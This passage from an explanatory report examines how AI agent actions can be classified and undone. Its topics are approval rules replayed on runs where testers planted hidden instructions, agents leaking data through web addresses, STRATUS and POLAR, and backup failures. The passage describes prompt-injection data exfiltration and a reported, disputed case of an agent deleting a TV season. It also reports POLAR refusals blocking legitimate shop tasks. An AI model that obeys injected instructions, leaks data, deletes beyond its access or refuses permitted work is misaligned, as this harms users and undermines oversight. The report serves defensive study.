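These differences don't establish which labels are right. To check Waghmare and Sufi's own labels, Sufi alone reviewed 150 tools. Sufi rated 148 of them, and only 75 ratings matched the original labels. Another 67 were more severe. Sufi made all but nine of the ratings by approving batches of suggestions from an AI system, so the check was hardly independent.

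The sample also included every tool from the two small classes R1 and R2, which were the hardest to agree on. Sufi agreed with 1 of the 31 "exactly restorable" labels and 30 of the 34 "irreversible" labels in the sample. If the sample had contained each class in its true proportion, the match rate would have been about 74% instead of 51%. An overseer can therefore trust a label more when it marks an action as irreversible than when it marks one as reversible.

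### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then examined which actions their classes would have held for approval. They used recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public tests. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted hidden instructions for the agent. The other 1,209 runs involved ordinary tasks.

The researchers compared three rules. The simplest requires confirmation before every action that writes something, and another requires it only before severe actions. Their own rule, the session guard, uses the five classes and also takes into account what happened earlier. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

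The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible:

| Rule | Attack actions held for approval | Approval requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask before severe actions** | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| **Ask before every write** | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| **Session guard** | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the rule about writes, with only nine more requests. The whole difference depends on how Waghmare and Sufi modelled visits to web pages. Fetching a page looks like reading, but an agent can put stolen data into the web address it requests, so the guard treated these visits as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the guard held only 18 of the 29 actions, the same number as the rule about writes.

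The assumption is reasonable, since agents can leak data that way. The result supports watching web requests closely, but it provides little evidence about whether the five classes add anything to a simple rule about writes. The classes also didn't reduce the number of approval requests, which stayed at about 1.6 per ordinary task. This matters because people shown many prompts tend to approve dangerous ones.

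The replay also can't show what would have happened next. A person might have approved the attack, or the agent might have tried another route after a refusal. 29 actions by one model are also too few to estimate how the guard would perform elsewhere.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

The most useful results in *Can You Undo It?* come from its recovery tests. In one set, an agent edited a file and another person sometimes edited it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

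| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| **An edit to another paragraph** | Later edit lost | File left as it was | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| **An edit to the same line** | Later edit lost | File left as it was | File left as it was |

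The results were the same for all four test files. Restoring the whole saved copy made the file match the original again, but it destroyed any work the other person had done. The merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit without losing anything when the two edits were in different places. Otherwise, it left the decision to a person.

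A database test had the same result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared the two states would have missed the lost row.

In a test with Git, a program that keeps the history of code, an agent saved a change and then a person saved another. The undo command removed the latest change, which was the person's, from the current history and left the agent's in place. A simple check of which change was latest prevented this.

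The shop can use a similar check for credits. To reverse the 40 euros, it would tell the database:

```
UPDATE balances SET credit = 0
WHERE customer = 8812 AND credit = 40
```

If the balance has changed since, the update matches no row and changes nothing, so a clerk can look into it. In the tests, these updates restored the old value when the row was unchanged and otherwise kept the newer one. They also worked when someone had changed a different row in the meantime. The monolith could check the credit, the order and the stock count in one transaction. In the distributed shop, the order might pass its check while the credit failed, so the changes made for the complaint would be only partly reversed.

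The tests also show that a tool's name doesn't determine its class. The same action, closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft, had different results. Reopening the tab restored the text of a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost drafts in a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. They used small artificial files and databases, and every later edit came between the agent's edit and the undo. The tests didn't cover edits made at the same moment as the undo, such as a clerk changing a balance in a busy shop.

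### Undoing afterwards or refusing beforehand

*STRATUS*, from the University of Illinois, IBM Research and Tsinghua University, lets agents repair cloud systems and undoes the repairs that don't work. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, instead refuses actions it can't find a way to undo.

In STRATUS, separate agents detect a fault, find its cause and try to fix it. Each repair attempt is a short transaction with a checkpoint. An undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and the system measures how severe the fault is before and after each attempt. If an attempt makes things worse, the undo agent reverses the actions taken in it, starting with the latest, and the repair agents try something else. STRATUS outperformed earlier repair agents by a factor of at least 1.5 on benchmark suites, and its developers found that undoing and retrying was key to solving complex problems.

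This works because a broken cloud service produces a signal, such as a rising error rate, that triggers the undo, whereas a wrongful credit produces no such signal. The approach also suits actions like restarting a service or changing a setting, which can usually be reversed.

POLAR looks for a way back before the agent acts. An expert first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how much is lost in the process. POLAR then searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial compensation scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The score of the whole sequence is the lowest of its steps:

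*score of the sequence = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n)*

In the version that Kang and colleagues tested, POLAR refuses any proposal that scores below 0.80. Suppose a stock correction scores 1, a credit 0.9 and an email 0. POLAR would allow the first two. If the agent proposed all three together, the combined score would be 0 and POLAR would refuse them, giving the email as the reason. An overseer can inspect both the reason and the plan for reversing the actions, though the plan does not guarantee that the reversal would succeed.

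Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With POLAR, the average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse. Five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, some of them much worse. The score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

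A likely explanation is that weak agents make many bad changes, so blocking some of them helps, while strong agents mostly make changes the customer asked for. Shop customers often want things that nobody can fully reverse, such as a final refund. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so a refusal that avoided a disaster would count no more than one that avoided a small error. It would make more sense for the shop to send low-scoring actions to a clerk than to refuse them outright. POLAR can do this, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for outright refusal.

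The two sets of results aren't comparable, since one concerns servers and the other conversations. Evidence about recovery is generally scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it required.

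The 27 works cover three distinct abilities: correcting the agent's own stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer still. Their collection doesn't cover the whole field, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so the small number they found probably isn't due to where they looked.

### A television season without a working backup

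When every other method fails, the shop depends on its backups. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit (Gil, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, 2026). *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026), also citing Aftonbladet, puts the loss at hundreds of days of work.

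TV4 investigated and blamed human error. According to Priestley (2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*), the broadcaster found that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed. TV4's explanation is better supported than the anonymous claim, though the news reports don't describe the records behind it. The raw footage survived, so editors could remake the season, but TV4 had to postpone it until 2027. Prada (2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*) also describes a full re-edit.

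Recovery is much the same whether a person or an agent deleted the files. TV4 had a backup, but it was useless when needed. Regularly restoring the backup is the only reliable way to discover such a fault in advance. Every week, the shop could load the previous night's copy onto an empty server, count the orders and compare a few balances with the live system. A message that the backup completed successfully isn't enough, because the program could have copied the wrong folder or an empty one.

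A tested backup can still be lost if it is stored with the original data. Good Morning America reported that deleting the volume at PocketOS also deleted the backups attached to it. The shop should keep at least one copy in a different account, with a password that no agent can find and a rule that prevents anyone from deleting it for a fixed period.

The monolith has one database to back up and test. A company with thirty services may have thirty databases. If each backup has a 99% chance of restoring correctly and the failures are independent, the chance that all thirty work is about 74% (0.99³⁰). The company is therefore more likely to lose some data, but if a single backup fails it loses the data of only one service, while a failed backup of the monolith could lose everything.
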